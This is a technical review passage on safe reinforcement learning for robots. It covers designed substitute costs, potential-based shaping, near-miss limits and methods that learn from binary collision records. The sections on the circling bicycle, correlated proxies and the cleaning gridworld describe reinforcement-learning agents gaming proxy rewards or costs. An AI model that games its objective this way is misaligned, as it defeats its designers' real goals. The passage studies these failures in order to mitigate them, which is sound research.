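A robot moving at $v$ metres per second that brakes at $b$ metres per second squared stops in $v^2/(2b)$ metres. With $b=2$, a robot at 1 m/s stops in 0.25 metres and a robot at 2 m/s stops in 1 metre. If both are 0.5 metres from a wall, the slower one can stop in time, but the faster one will hit the wall at about 1.4 m/s even if it brakes fully. A margin cost with $m=0.2$ is zero for both at that distance. If the faster robot doesn't brake, its cost becomes 1 when it is 0.2 metres from the wall, where even full braking would leave it hitting the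 wall at about 1.8 m/s.

Yu and colleagues describe the same situation for a car that is too close to an obstacle at high speed. A designer can account for this by setting the margin to 1 metre, the robot's stopping distance at top speed. But the robot then can't use the doorway even at 0.3 m/s, when it could stop in about 2 centimetres.

Ma and colleagues explain that distance alone isn't enough because motors apply force, which changes position only by first changing speed. The speed-aware cost accounts for this, but it is inaccurate because its required clearance, $m+kv$, grows linearly with speed, whereas stopping distance grows with the square of speed. For $m=0.2$ and a top speed of 2 m/s, $k$ must be at least 0.4 for the clearance to cover the stopping distance at every speed. The rule then requires 0.6 metres at 1 m/s, more than twice the stopping distance, which is why the table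 shows a cost of 1 for a robot that could still stop.

The designer could use the braking formula, but would have to know $b$. On a wet floor that halves the braking, the fast robot needs 2 metres to stop. Yu and colleagues criticise hand-written safety functions as too cautious, because they mark out a smaller safe region than the robot really has. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise concludes that methods based on such functions may miss part of the largest possible safe region.

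A third option is to learn the safe region, as *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) does for a simulated car on a slippery road. Its cost is zero inside that region and rises to a maximum of 1 as the car moves further outside it. Unlike a binary cost, it is higher for a severe departure than for a slight one.

### Costs that cancel out

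The approach cost counts every move towards an obstacle and ignores every move away. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a similar asymmetry in the reward for a simulated bicycle built by Randløv and Alstrøm. The bicycle earned reward for getting closer to its goal and lost nothing for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. The approach cost discourages circling, because every loop near a pillar adds cost, and a robot can reduce its total by hardly moving.

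Counting moves away as negative cost gives the signed change in clearance, but its sum over an episode of $T$ steps depends only on the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(z_{t-1}-z_t)=z_0-z_T.$$

A robot that starts 2 metres from the nearest obstacle, scrapes a pillar and finishes 3 metres from the nearest obstacle has a total cost of −1. A robot that starts at the same distance, touches nothing and parks at a circle half a metre from a pillar has a total cost of 1.5. He and colleagues also tried this cost, and it failed because negative values make a limit of zero meaningless.

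The cancellation makes the signed change useless as a measure of danger, but it lets a designer add a term to the binary cost without changing which policies are feasible. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the corresponding result for rewards. The designer picks any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and uses

$$c'(s,a,s')=c(s,a)+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

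Over an episode, the discounted sum of the added terms is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the episode never ends and $\Phi$ is bounded, the first term on the right goes to zero. What remains depends on the starting state, which the policy doesn't control, so

$$J_{c'}(\pi)=J_c(\pi)-\mathbb E[\Phi(s_0)],\qquad\text{and}\qquad J_c(\pi)\le d\iff J_{c'}(\pi)\le d-\mathbb E[\Phi(s_0)].$$

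The designer has to shift the limit by the same amount as the total cost. Let $\Phi=\max(0,\,1-z)$, and let the robot always start 0.6 metres from a pillar, where $\Phi=0.4$. A collision limit of 0.05 then becomes −0.35. If the designer leaves the limit at 0.05, the robot may cause 0.45 collisions per run, nine times the intended limit. If $\Phi=-z$ instead, the same mistake makes the limit 0.6 too strict, and no policy can meet it.

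This kind of shaping gives the robot an earlier signal. With $\gamma=0.99$, moving from 0.6 to 0.5 metres from the pillar immediately incurs a cost of 0.095, even without a collision. However, the total for a clean episode is $-\Phi(s_0)$ regardless of what the robot did. A learner that evaluates actions by their recorded totals therefore still gets no information from a clean batch, and the Lagrange multiplier changes exactly as it would without shaping. Only a critic that updates from one step to the next can use the earlier signal. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that such a learner makes the same updates as one that receives no shaping but starts with $\Phi$ added to its value estimates. For a cost critic, the potential is an initial estimate of danger that clean experience gradually removes.

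No other kind of added term is harmless in every environment. Ng and colleagues proved this for rewards, and Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) showed in *Calculus on MDPs* that it stays true under a mild condition even when the designer knows which moves are possible. The margin, graded and approach costs can therefore change which policy is best. Methods that spread an episode's recorded cost over its steps also keep the feasible set unchanged if they preserve the total.

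When episodes end, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ no longer vanishes and can change which behaviour the learner prefers. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states, worth 0 and 100, that have potentials of 1,000 and 10. The learner then prefers the worthless state whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 10/99. The toy robot can go wrong in the same way. Take $\Phi=-z$, no discount and a time limit. A robot that taps one pillar and finishes 3 metres from everything gets $1-3=-2$, while a robot that touches nothing and finishes 1 metre from a pillar gets −1 (both plus the same constant for the start), so the robot that collided has the lower cost. Grześ shows that setting the potential to zero in the last state of every episode, including those stopped by the time limit, removes the error.

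A smooth potential can also give the cost of a single step the wrong sign. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows that with a positive potential, an increase smaller than $\Phi(s)(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ produces a negative shaping term. At 0.2 metres from a pillar, where $\Phi=0.8$, any step that brings the robot less than 8 millimetres closer has a negative cost. At 60 decisions per second, that means any approach slower than about 0.48 m/s. The totals are still correct, but early in training the critic learns that approaching a pillar slowly is good.

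The practical gain may also be small. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that potential-based rewards sped up a humanoid robot's learning only marginally compared with ordinary shaping, though they were much less sensitive to how the designer scaled them.

### Converting a limit on collisions into a limit on near misses

A limit of $d=0.05$ collisions per run does not by itself determine how many near misses to allow. If a fraction $\rho$ of near misses turn into collisions, the expected number of collisions per run is $J_c=\rho N$, where $N$ is the expected number of near misses per run, so the limit on near misses is $N\le d/\rho$. This allows five near misses per run at $\rho=0.01$ and one at $\rho=0.05$.

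The fraction $\rho$ of near misses that become collisions depends on the policy. Suppose one policy has 10 near misses per run, each with a 1% chance of a collision, and another has 4, each with a 5% chance. The first causes 0.1 collisions per run on average and the second 0.2, so a learner that minimises near misses will choose the policy that collides twice as often. Training pushes $\rho$ up, because a learner that is allowed a fixed number of near misses will have them where reward is highest. If fast passes bring more reward than slow ones, the near misses will be fast passes, and $\rho$ will rise.

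*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes the general pattern for rewards. Designers choose a proxy because it correlates with the true goal under some familiar behaviour, called the base policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes when people drive normally. Optimising the proxy takes the learner to states that the base policy rarely visits, where the correlation may no longer hold.

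Learners can exploit a proxy even when it correlates strongly with the true reward at the start of training. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) measured this correlation over 30 runs per policy. It was lower for fully trained policies than for early ones but still high, and the learners exploited the proxy anyway.

Laidlaw and colleagues keep the learner close to the base policy by penalising differences in how often the two visit each state and take each action, and they prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. CPO's cap on policy change limits only each update, so a long series of small updates can still take the policy arbitrarily far from the base policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead train against the worst proxy that has a given correlation with the true reward. The equivalent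 for near misses would be to assume the highest plausible $\rho$, which in the example means allowing one near miss per run instead of five.

Estimating $\rho$ to within 10% takes about 100 collisions, which brings back the original difficulty. An upper bound is easier to get. By the rule of three, if 300 near misses include no collision, $\rho$ is below about 1% with 95% confidence, which justifies a limit of five. The bound holds only for the kind of near miss in the sample, so the designer would need a new sample after the policy changes substantially.

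In some cases, the conversion is exact. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) uses a simulated cleaning task whose training signal deliberately differs from the true objective. An identity specific to this task turns a hard cap on the cost signal into a fixed bound on true performance. A limit of zero on a margin cost also needs no conversion, because a robot that avoids every near miss also avoids every collision.

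The designer can also avoid conversion by giving each cost its own limit. *BAP-SRL* (2026), a planner for vehicles at busy intersections, keeps a binary collision cost for each road user and adds a separate graded risk cost. A poorly chosen limit on risk can make the vehicle too cautious, but it can't loosen the limit on collisions.

### Sensing errors and falls

All four formulas depend on the robot knowing its clearance. He and colleagues consider it unrealistic to know the distance to the hazard at every step, as hand-tuned margins require. Even a good sensor has errors, and these affect each cost very differently.

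Suppose the range finder's errors are independent from step to step, with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. A robot that stays 0.22 metres from a wall never enters a margin of 0.2 metres, but the sensor readings place it inside the margin on about 16% of steps. With a limit of zero, each false alarm raises the multiplier. Noise distorts the approach cost more, because that cost counts every apparent decrease in clearance and ignores every increase. A robot that stands still for 1,000 steps appears to approach the wall by about 11 metres in total.

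The speed-aware cost also needs a closing speed. If the robot computes it from two readings 0.1 seconds apart, the error is about 0.28 m/s, which shifts the required clearance by 11 centimetres when $k=0.4$. Ma and colleagues consider it dangerous to make decisions without knowing the speed of surrounding vehicles, and their method does not cover that case.

Obstacles that the sensor misses altogether are a more serious problem. A laser beam can pass through a glass door, so the robot may read a large clearance until it hits the glass. The collision then adds nothing to the total cost unless the designer has kept the binary cost, which the bumper triggers on impact.

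For falls, there is no obvious distance to measure. Body tilt is a candidate, and Kim and colleagues limit it for their walking robots. But a running robot may lean safely, while a robot whose foot has just slipped may be upright and already certain to fall. A designer who doesn't know how tilt relates to falling can't tell whether a threshold is too strict or too lax.

Achiam and colleagues add a learned prediction of danger to the cost, which doesn't require measuring the distance to unsafe states. Because the prediction is never negative, adding it can shrink the feasible set but never enlarge it. However, it may not make the agent any more cautious before the first fall.

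### When a known error is better than learning by collision

The argument for a substitute cost is that its errors can be easy to find. A designer can measure the doorways in a building and calculate which ones a margin will make impassable. If the calculation misses one, the robot stops in front of it, which reveals the mistake without a collision.

This defence works when the designer adds the substitute to the binary cost and keeps the old limit, provided that some feasible policy can still do the task and the sensor detects the obstacles that matter. The designer can usually check these conditions for obstacles, but the defence is much weaker for falls because nobody can say in advance whether a tilt threshold will be too strict or too loose.

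A margin's value also depends on how bad a collision is. In the toy example, a margin that closes the gap loses nothing if a collision causes more than 20 points of damage, because the detour is then the better route. If the gap is harmless, the margin lowers reward in every run, and because the robot never enters the gap, someone has to review the routes it avoids to find the mistake.

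## Simulation experiments that use only the binary record

A designer without a reliable distance measure still has the record of collisions and falls. Several methods train an additional model on past violations and use its predictions on steps where the recorded cost is zero. These methods have been tested only in simulators, where a learner can crash thousands of times without damaging anything.

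### Predicting the next violation

The oldest of these methods is the learned term that Achiam and colleagues added to CPO's cost in most of their 2017 experiments, as a margin for estimation errors:

$$c^+(s,a,s')=c(s,a,s')+\Delta(s,a,s'),$$

where $\Delta$ is the predicted probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state within the next $h$ steps. A learned model supplies the prediction, and they update it at every iteration. A pillar that the robot is likely to hit five steps from now therefore adds cost now.

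The prediction also tightens the limit. If the model is accurate and violations are isolated, each expected violation shows up in the predictions for the $h$ steps before it. Without discounting, this gives

$$J_{c^+}\approx(h+1)\,J_c.$$

With $h=10$, a limit of 0.05 on $c^+$ allows only about 0.0045 collisions per run, so the toy robot can take the gap in fewer than one run in twenty, compared with one in two under the binary cost. The limit tightens less when violations come in long stretches, because $\Delta$ can't exceed 1 on any step. A robot that spends 100 steps in an unsafe area has a cost of at most about 210, a little over twice the binary cost.

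In three of the four tests that used the prediction, the Circle tasks, violations could come in stretches. A simulated point, four-legged robot or humanoid earned reward for running in a wide circle, and each step outside a smaller safe region cost 1. There were no walls, so a robot could cross the boundary and come back, and it could collect many unsafe steps quickly. In the remaining test, the four-legged robot collected apples and had to avoid bombs, so each bomb was a separate violation. With the prediction in the constraint, the true cost stayed closer to the limit, which offset almost all of CPO's approximation error. The gain was small because CPO nearly met the limit without the prediction.

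Achiam and colleagues report the cost of successive policies, not a total count of violations, so the experiment doesn't show how many violations the prediction prevented. It also provides little evidence about rare collisions, because before the first violation the model has only safe steps to learn from. Its training data then gives no basis for predicting anything but zero, and $c^+$ equals $c$.

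### Overestimating danger on purpose

Bharadhwaj and colleagues introduced Conservative Safety Critics in 2020, also for a learner that receives only a 0/1 failure signal. Their critic learns from the usual target $y=c+\gamma Q(s',a')$, but two extra terms make it pessimistic:

$$\min_Q\ \alpha\Big(-\mathbb E_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]+\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_D\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

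Here $D$ is the replay buffer, $\pi$ is the current policy and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pessimism. The first term raises the scores of actions that the current policy would choose, and the second lowers the scores of actions already in the buffer. For a critic that stores a separate number for each state and action, the minimum is

$$Q(s,a)=y+\alpha\Big(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}-1\Big),$$

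where $\mu(a\mid s)$ is the share of action $a$ among the buffer's actions in state $s$.

Suppose the toy robot took the gap in 10% of the runs in its buffer, and its policy now takes it in 20%. With $\alpha=0.5$, the value in the experiments, the critic scores the gap at 0.6 when its true risk is 0.1, and scores the detour about 0.06 too low. Averaged over the policy's choices, the critic never underestimates the risk, but it can underestimate the risk of a single action. If the policy has instead dropped from 20% to 10%, the gap's score is 0.25 too low, and the critic rates the gap as safer than the detour.

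The size of the overestimate therefore depends on how new a behaviour is, not on how dangerous it is. Before the first violation all the targets are zero, and the critic discourages changes of behaviour equally whether they lead towards a pillar or away from one. This can delay the first collision, but it gives the robot no information about where the collision would happen.

The robot also screens its actions with the critic, accepting only those that score no higher than $(1-\gamma)(\chi-\hat V)$. Here $\chi$ is the probability of failure per episode that the designer tolerates, and $\hat V$ is the share of recent episodes that failed. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\chi=0.03$ and no recent failures, the threshold is 0.0003, so even a small error in the critic can make the robot reject a safe action. When $\hat V$ exceeds $\chi$, the threshold is negative, and the robot will often have to take the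 lowest-scoring action it sampled.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also bound the failure probability of each new policy. With high probability it is at most

$$\chi+\zeta-\frac{\Delta_Q}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\zeta$ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate and $\Delta_Q$ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the cost advantage. The last term is the slack from CPO's theorem, so the pessimism is there to cancel it. In the worst case, with $\varepsilon=2$ and the experiments' settings of $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, cancelling it takes an overestimate of more than 28. The critic's scores are at most 1, so no overestimate can be that large. If $\varepsilon$ is only 0.01, an overestimate of 0.14 is enough, but nobody can know $\varepsilon$ before the update.

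Another theorem shows that total failures grow only as the square root of the number of steps if the designer lowers $\chi$ over time on a suitable schedule. The proof sums the bound over all updates, so it also depends on the overestimate cancelling the slack.

The experiments covered five simulated tasks:

- a point that crosses a maze with traps
- a car that does the same
- a robot arm that pushes a block without toppling it
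- the same arm, keeping a block inside a boundary
- a four-legged robot that walks without falling

For the last task, all the learners started from a controller that could already stand. The failure rate was up to 50% lower than with earlier safe-exploration methods. CPO and a method with an ensemble of 20 critics also ended close to zero failures per episode, so most of the reduction came early in training. Even with $\chi=0$ the learner failed quite a few times, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute mainly to the critic's errors early in training. They state that an agent with only a binary signal must fail a few times.

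It isn't clear that pessimism produced the gain. Bharadhwaj and colleagues found nearly the same performance with $\alpha$ at 0.05, 0.5 and 5, although a hundredfold change should have mattered if the overestimate were the main cause. Screening actions may explain part of the result.

In another test, the car's buffer held 1,000 steps before training began, each marked as inside or outside a trap. These steps gave the methods information they would otherwise have had to get from their first violations. Every method then failed less often, and the conservative critic improved the most.

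### Timid learners

A learner can also avoid failure by making no progress on the task. Achiam and colleagues saw this when they trained a simulated four-legged robot with a fixed penalty instead of a constraint. With a penalty of 1 the robot ignored the cost, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder version of the problem on two Safety Gym tasks, where the conservative critic satisfied the constraint better than a newer method but performed worse on the task.

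Mani and colleagues attribute this to the order of events in training. A learner fails often early on, and the heavy penalties it receives then keep influencing it later. To show this, they used a small grid world in which an agent has to cross an island without stepping into the water, which ends the episode with a penalty. An ordinary deep Q-network learned to assign low values to all states, including safe ones, and moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until time ran out. When they gave the same network each square's distance to the nearest water, it learned to reach the goal.

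A robot with only a binary record doesn't have that distance, so the SRPL method instead estimates the number of steps until the next violation. After each episode, it labels every step with the number of actions that remained before the first unsafe state. If the toy robot hits a pillar at step 100, step 90 gets the label 10. If the episode has no violation, every step gets the largest label, which means "safe within the prediction horizon". A neural network learns to predict the probability of each label from the state, and the policy receives these probabilities as extra inputs. The cost and the limit stay the same, so SRPL can't change which policies are feasible.

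Mani and colleagues added SRPL to four constrained algorithms: CPO; TRPO-PID, a Lagrangian method with a steadier multiplier; SauteRL, which adds the remaining budget to the state; and CRPO, which alternates between raising reward and lowering cost. The table shows results for two simulated tasks. In the first, a hand turns a pen, and the table gives the total number of times it failed by dropping the pen during training. In the second, a car drives in traffic, and the table gives the total cost of its collisions during training. The last column is the car's success rate at the end of training.

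| Algorithm | Pen drops, without → with SRPL | Driving cost, without → with SRPL | Driving success, without → with SRPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6,667 → 4,797 | 2,715 → 1,997 | 9% → 47% |
| TRPO-PID | 6,629 → 5,311 | 2,471 → 2,001 | 8% → 12% |
| SauteRL | 9,100 → 6,316 | 10,170 → 8,682 | 8% → 15% |
| CRPO | 5,752 → 4,626 | 2,966 → 2,889 | 22% → 53% |

SRPL reduced pen drops by 20% to 31%, but the hand still dropped the pen more than 4,600 times in the best case. In driving, the reduction for CRPO was well within the variation between runs. Task performance improved more, which fits the claim that the method mainly corrects excessive caution. In two Safety Gym tasks with a cost limit of 10 per episode, SRPL lowered CPO's average cost over training only from about 16 to 15.

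SauteRL did badly on the pen and driving tasks. Mani and colleagues suspect that the remaining budget gives the learner no information in these tasks, because it doesn't change until a violation happens.

A simpler version that gave CPO a single predicted probability of failure, similar to the conservative critic's score, didn't help, because CPO's own cost critic already contains that information. A distribution over steps did help, more so when the model learned from the robot's whole history rather than only its latest policy. A model trained on one Safety Gym task also sped up learning on another.

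The model predicts only a limited number of steps ahead. Mani and colleagues give the example of a long one-way track that ends in an unsafe state. A robot at the start of the track can't avoid that state, but the model rates the robot as safe because the danger is too many steps away. Before the first violation, every step has the same label, so the extra inputs are the same everywhere and don't help the policy.

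Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) later reported mixed results for SRPL in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*. They trained five constrained algorithms with and without SRPL on recorded traffic scenarios from Waymo and NuPlan, with a cost of 2 for a crash or for leaving the road. They evaluated the trained policies on 1,000 new scenarios from each collection and did not compare total violations during training.

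| Algorithm | Waymo cost, without → with SRPL | NuPlan cost, without → with SRPL | Waymo success | NuPlan success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52 | 3.26 → 1.33 | 88% → 82% | 79% → 78% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 → 1.54 | 1.57 → 1.15 | 81% → 90% | 72% → 66% |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 → 1.22 | 2.49 → 5.17 | 67% → 92% | 52% → 71% |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 → 1.60 | 1.56 → 3.52 | 82% → 83% | 92% → 74% |
| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25 | 3.24 → 2.75 | 89% → 93% | 78% → 85% |

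The cost fell for four of the five algorithms on the Waymo scenarios but more than doubled for two algorithms on NuPlan. CPO, which gained most in the earlier driving test, became safer but reached its destination less often. Keswani and Bhattacharyya suggest that CPO's small steps and the safety predictions together make it too cautious in complex scenes, but they don't test this explanation. Replaying the human drivers' recorded routes gave a cost of 0.16 on Waymo and 0.07 on NuPlan, far below that of every learned policy.

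Keswani and Bhattacharyya's significance tests compare policies over 1,000 scenarios, but each algorithm had only four training runs, so the tests don't show that a new round of training would give the same ranking. SRPL's clearest benefit was with noisy sensors. When the researchers added noise to the laser readings, plain CPO's cost rose from about 2 to over 10 even at fairly low noise levels, while CPO with SRPL stayed below 3 at every level tested.

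### A verdict on the whole run

All these methods need to know on which step the violation happened. A person who watches a robot may only say at the end whether the run was acceptable. Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, use such verdicts to estimate which steps were to blame. Their model reads a run step by step and gives each step a credit $P_t$ between 0 and 1. The product of the credits is the estimated probability that the run was acceptable,

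$$\hat p=\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}P_t,$$

and training adjusts the credits until these products match the verdicts. Since no credit exceeds 1, further steps can lower the estimate but never raise it. The method therefore assumes that later actions can't undo a violation, which is true of a collision. It would not suit a supervisor who forgives a robot for straying once it returns.

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the learner can use an ordinary cost and limit:

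$$\tilde c_t=-\ln P_t,\qquad \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\tilde c_t\Big]\le-\ln d,$$

where $d$ is the share of runs that should be acceptable. If three steps have credits of 1, 0.95 and 0.1, the run's estimated probability of being acceptable is 0.095, and the costs are 0, 0.05 and 2.3. Low and colleagues set $d=0.9$, which gives a limit of about 0.105, and then train the policy with a Lagrangian method.

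The limit on the summed cost is stricter than the designer's request, because the average of the logarithms is never above the logarithm of the average. Suppose the model gives every bad run a probability of 0.1 and every good run a probability of 1. Requiring an average probability of at least 0.9 allows about 11% bad runs, but the limit on the summed cost allows only 4.6%. If the model instead gives bad runs a probability of 0.01, the limit allows 2.3%.

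In the main experiments, a simulator rejected every run whose hidden total cost exceeded 25, so a rejection applied to the whole run rather than to a single collision. On the eight tasks in the main comparison, the final TraCeS policies had average costs between 11 and 24, all under the limit. A simpler method with the same information exceeded the limit on five of the eight tasks, and PPO-Lagrangian, which received the true cost and the limit, exceeded it on three. TraCeS earned less reward than PPO-Lagrangian on three of the four running tasks in this group.

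Low and colleagues measure efficiency by the number of labels used. TraCeS used between about 2,700 and 5,800 labelled runs per task, compared with 6,000 or 12,000 for the simpler method, because it selects the runs where its cost estimates vary most for labelling. But the robot has already driven every run that could be selected, so fewer labels don't mean fewer violations. In a small test where a person labelled the runs, 100 labels per training run were enough for TraCeS to beat two competing methods at keeping a simulated runner from falling.

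TraCeS's estimated cost usually peaks near the step where the hidden total crosses 25. This is less useful for a robot with a bumper switch, because TraCeS can recover what the bumper would have recorded but gives little earlier warning. Nine out of ten passes through the gap end without a collision, and the credits in each of those passes must multiply to about 1, so entering the gap must have a credit of about 1. An accurate model therefore assigns the cost to the collision rather than to the decision to enter the gap. If every verdict so far is "acceptable", credits of 1 on every step fit the data perfectly, and the estimated cost is zero.

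### Spreading a stop signal over earlier steps

*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, from August 2026, does assign cost to the steps before a violation. Its method, RCI, works offline: the learner trains on a fixed log of past runs and doesn't drive the robot. A supervisor or an automatic monitor stops each logged run at its first unsafe step, so a run's total cost $C$ is 1 if someone stopped it and 0 otherwise. A sequence model then learns to predict $C$ from the part of the run seen so far. If $\hat C_t$ is its prediction after step $t$, with $\hat C_{-1}=0$, the new cost of the step is

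$$\tilde c_t=\hat C_t-\hat C_{t-1},$$

and the last step also receives the remaining error, $C-\hat C_T$.

In the toy example, an accurate model raises its prediction from 0 to 0.1 when the robot enters the gap. If the robot then collides, the prediction rises to 1, so the entry has a cost of 0.1 and the collision a cost of 0.9. If it passes safely, the entry has a cost of 0.1 and the exit a cost of −0.1. The total is 1 for the collision and 0 for the safe pass, as in the original record. The negative costs keep these totals correct and distinguish RCI from a near-miss cost, which would also penalize a safe pass.

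The theorem holds because the new costs of every run add up to its recorded cost, so every policy has the same expected total cost as before. The same policies are therefore feasible, the Lagrangian has the same value for every policy and multiplier, and the best policy is unchanged. A poor prediction model puts the cost on the wrong steps, but the theorem still holds because the correction on the last step restores the total.

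The theorem applies to undiscounted totals, but the learner's critic discounts costs. Suppose a lane change at step 80 raises the prediction from 0 to 0.6 and a crash follows at step 100. With $\gamma=0.99$, the discounted total is 0.37 for the recorded cost and 0.41 for the new costs. If the prediction instead falls back to 0 at step 100 without a crash, the new costs have a discounted total of about 0.05, while the recorded total is 0. In this example, the new costs make the learner more cautious. Replacing $\hat C_t-\hat C_{t-1}$ with $\gamma\hat C_t-\hat C_{t-1}$, and keeping the recorded cost, would turn the method into the potential-based shaping of Ng and colleagues, which preserves discounted totals apart from the starting value.

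RCI computes each cost from the whole run so far, but the critic receives only the current state and action. If the same state can follow either careful or reckless behavior, the critic averages over the two cases. The theorem also concerns exact expected costs, whereas an offline learner has to estimate them from a log that may contain few runs like those of the new policy.

The experiments used 5,000 logged episodes each for simulated highway driving and for a robot arm that must reach a target without entering a spherical hazard zone. The policies that produced the logs had learned only to maximise reward. The experiments compared a constrained offline learner trained on RCI's new costs with the same learner trained on the raw record, on the output of a danger classifier, and on reward alone. RCI cut violation rates roughly fivefold. The highway record came from a margin cost, so its violations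 were mostly near misses.

Maps of the learned critics suggest a reason for RCI's advantage. The critic trained on the raw record assigned cost to the final unsafe arrangement of cars but almost none to positions just short of it. With RCI, the predicted cost rose gradually along the approach. RCI also kept its advantage when the stop signals were up to 15 steps early or late, and when the researchers flipped 20% of the labels at random.

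The loss of reward was not statistically significant ($p=0.35$), but the comparison used only a few training runs, so it can't rule out a loss. With a strict budget, the car kept large distances and then left the highway, so RCI doesn't eliminate excessive caution. According to the paper, the model finds steps that tend to precede violations, which need not be the steps that cause them.

This fivefold reduction is in the violation rate of RCI's finished policies. It isn't comparable with the 20% to 31% fewer pen drops under SRPL or the conservative critic's reduction of up to 50%, which both count failures during training. Training RCI caused no new violations, but the log had to contain some already, because a log without any stops would give every step a cost of zero.

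How the final policy was selected also matters. The researchers trained several policies for each method with different budgets and reported the one with the fewest violations. This is easy in a simulator, but on a real robot each candidate would need test drives, and many of them, because violations are rare.

### Steps of cost 1 that differ in severity

None of these methods accounts for how severe a violation was, which Mani and colleagues list as a limitation of their own. In 2024, Eckel and colleagues tried to recover some of that information from the binary record by tracking the longest unbroken run of costly steps. They argue that long violations do more harm, and that brief ones at the edge of an unsafe area are more informative because steps near the boundary help the critic learn where danger begins.

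Their metric is the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC. For each run $\tau$ in a batch $D$, it divides the longest stretch, $m_\tau$, by the length of the run, $l_\tau$. It keeps the largest value in the batch and averages over batches:

$$\text{EMCC}=\mathbb E_D\Big[\max_{\tau\in D}\frac{m_\tau}{l_\tau}\Big].$$

In a run of 50 steps, the metric is 0.16 if the longest violation lasts eight steps and 0.06 if it lasts three. Eckel and colleagues calculate it separately for each third of training because they expect the most exploration at the start. They also average over only the worst batches to emphasize the longest violations.

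One experiment used Circle2D, a small task in which an agent moves towards the centre of a forbidden disc and has to find a corridor that lets it get closer safely. Each step in the forbidden region adds a cost of 1, and the limit is 5 per 50-step episode. Only one of five algorithms learned to use the corridor within the limit in the second-easiest of four versions, and none did in the two hardest.

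EMCC measures how long a violation lasts, which is a poor guide to severity when the harm happens in an instant. A robot that hits a wall at full speed and bounces off violates the constraint for one step, while a robot that leans gently on the wall for ten steps scores ten times worse. If a collision ends the run, the violation always lasts one step, and dividing by the length of the run gives a crash at step 10 a score of 0.1 and a crash at step 50 a score of 0.02.

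The metric also depends on the batch size, because it takes a maximum over the episodes in a batch. Suppose one episode in ten has ten consecutive costly steps out of 50 and the others have none. The EMCC is 0.02 with one episode per batch and about 0.13 with ten, although the robot behaves identically. In the Circle2D experiments, CPO and one Lagrangian method used ten episodes per batch and the other three algorithms used one, so the two groups' scores aren't directly comparable.

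*AutoCost* and other work on distance-based costs add information that the binary record lacks. But a designer who wants to distinguish a hard impact from a light touch has to measure the impact itself, as Wendl and colleagues did when they used the race car's kinetic energy as the cost.

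## Simulation experiments with distance-based and near-miss costs

A simulator stores the exact position of every pillar, so experimenters can give a learner a distance-based cost without building a reliable sensor. Several groups have done this and compared the results with those from training on the recorded violations alone. Most used Safety Gym or its later relative, Safety Gymnasium.

### Tasks and robots

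A Safety Gym task combines an objective, a type of obstacle and a robot. In the Goal task the robot moves to a marked circle, and in the Push task it pushes a box into one. Hazards are marked patches of floor that the robot can cross, while pillars are solid. The simplest robot, the point, has one motor for turning and one for moving forwards or backwards. The car has two independently driven wheels, and the doggo has four legs with three controls each. Every robot also has a simulated laser range finder with separate readings for each kind of object, so the learner doesn't have to distinguish goals from pillars.

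What counts as a cost varies. In the Safety Gymnasium tasks that *SB-TRPO* (2025) describes, it can come from touching a hazard, leaving a safe region or exceeding a speed limit, and its scale depends on the task. Even within one paper the cost may not be binary throughout. He and colleagues present *AutoCost* as a remedy for binary costs, but their appendix defines the hazard cost as

$$c=\max(0,\ R-d),$$

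where $R$ is the hazard's radius and $d$ is the distance to it. If the radius is 0.2 metres, a robot at the centre adds 0.2 per step and a robot that clips the edge adds almost nothing. Only their pillar tasks, where contact costs 1, have a strictly binary cost.

### Setting the limit to zero, and below zero

He et al. first tested two standard algorithms, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which clips each policy update to keep it small. With a cost limit of 0.5 per episode, the average cost of both settled at about 0.5. With a limit of zero, both still had violations after training converged. They then tried negative limits and three hand-made costs. The table shows how the converged policies behaved.

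| Change | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of −0.1 | Almost no violations, large loss of reward | No real change |
| Limit of −1 | No violations, large loss of reward | No real change |
| Cost for each move towards the nearest obstacle | No violations, low reward | Almost no violations, satisfactory reward |
| Signed change in distance | Violations continue | Violations continue |
| Cost of 1 on each step that doesn't increase the distance | No violations, very low reward | Almost no violations, very low reward |

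CPO and Lagrangian methods react differently to a negative cost limit because of their update formulas. CPO treats every policy as over the limit, even after a batch with no violations, so each update has to lower the predicted cost further, even if this reduces reward. In a Lagrangian method, a lower limit only makes the multiplier grow faster, which has no effect on batches with no violations.

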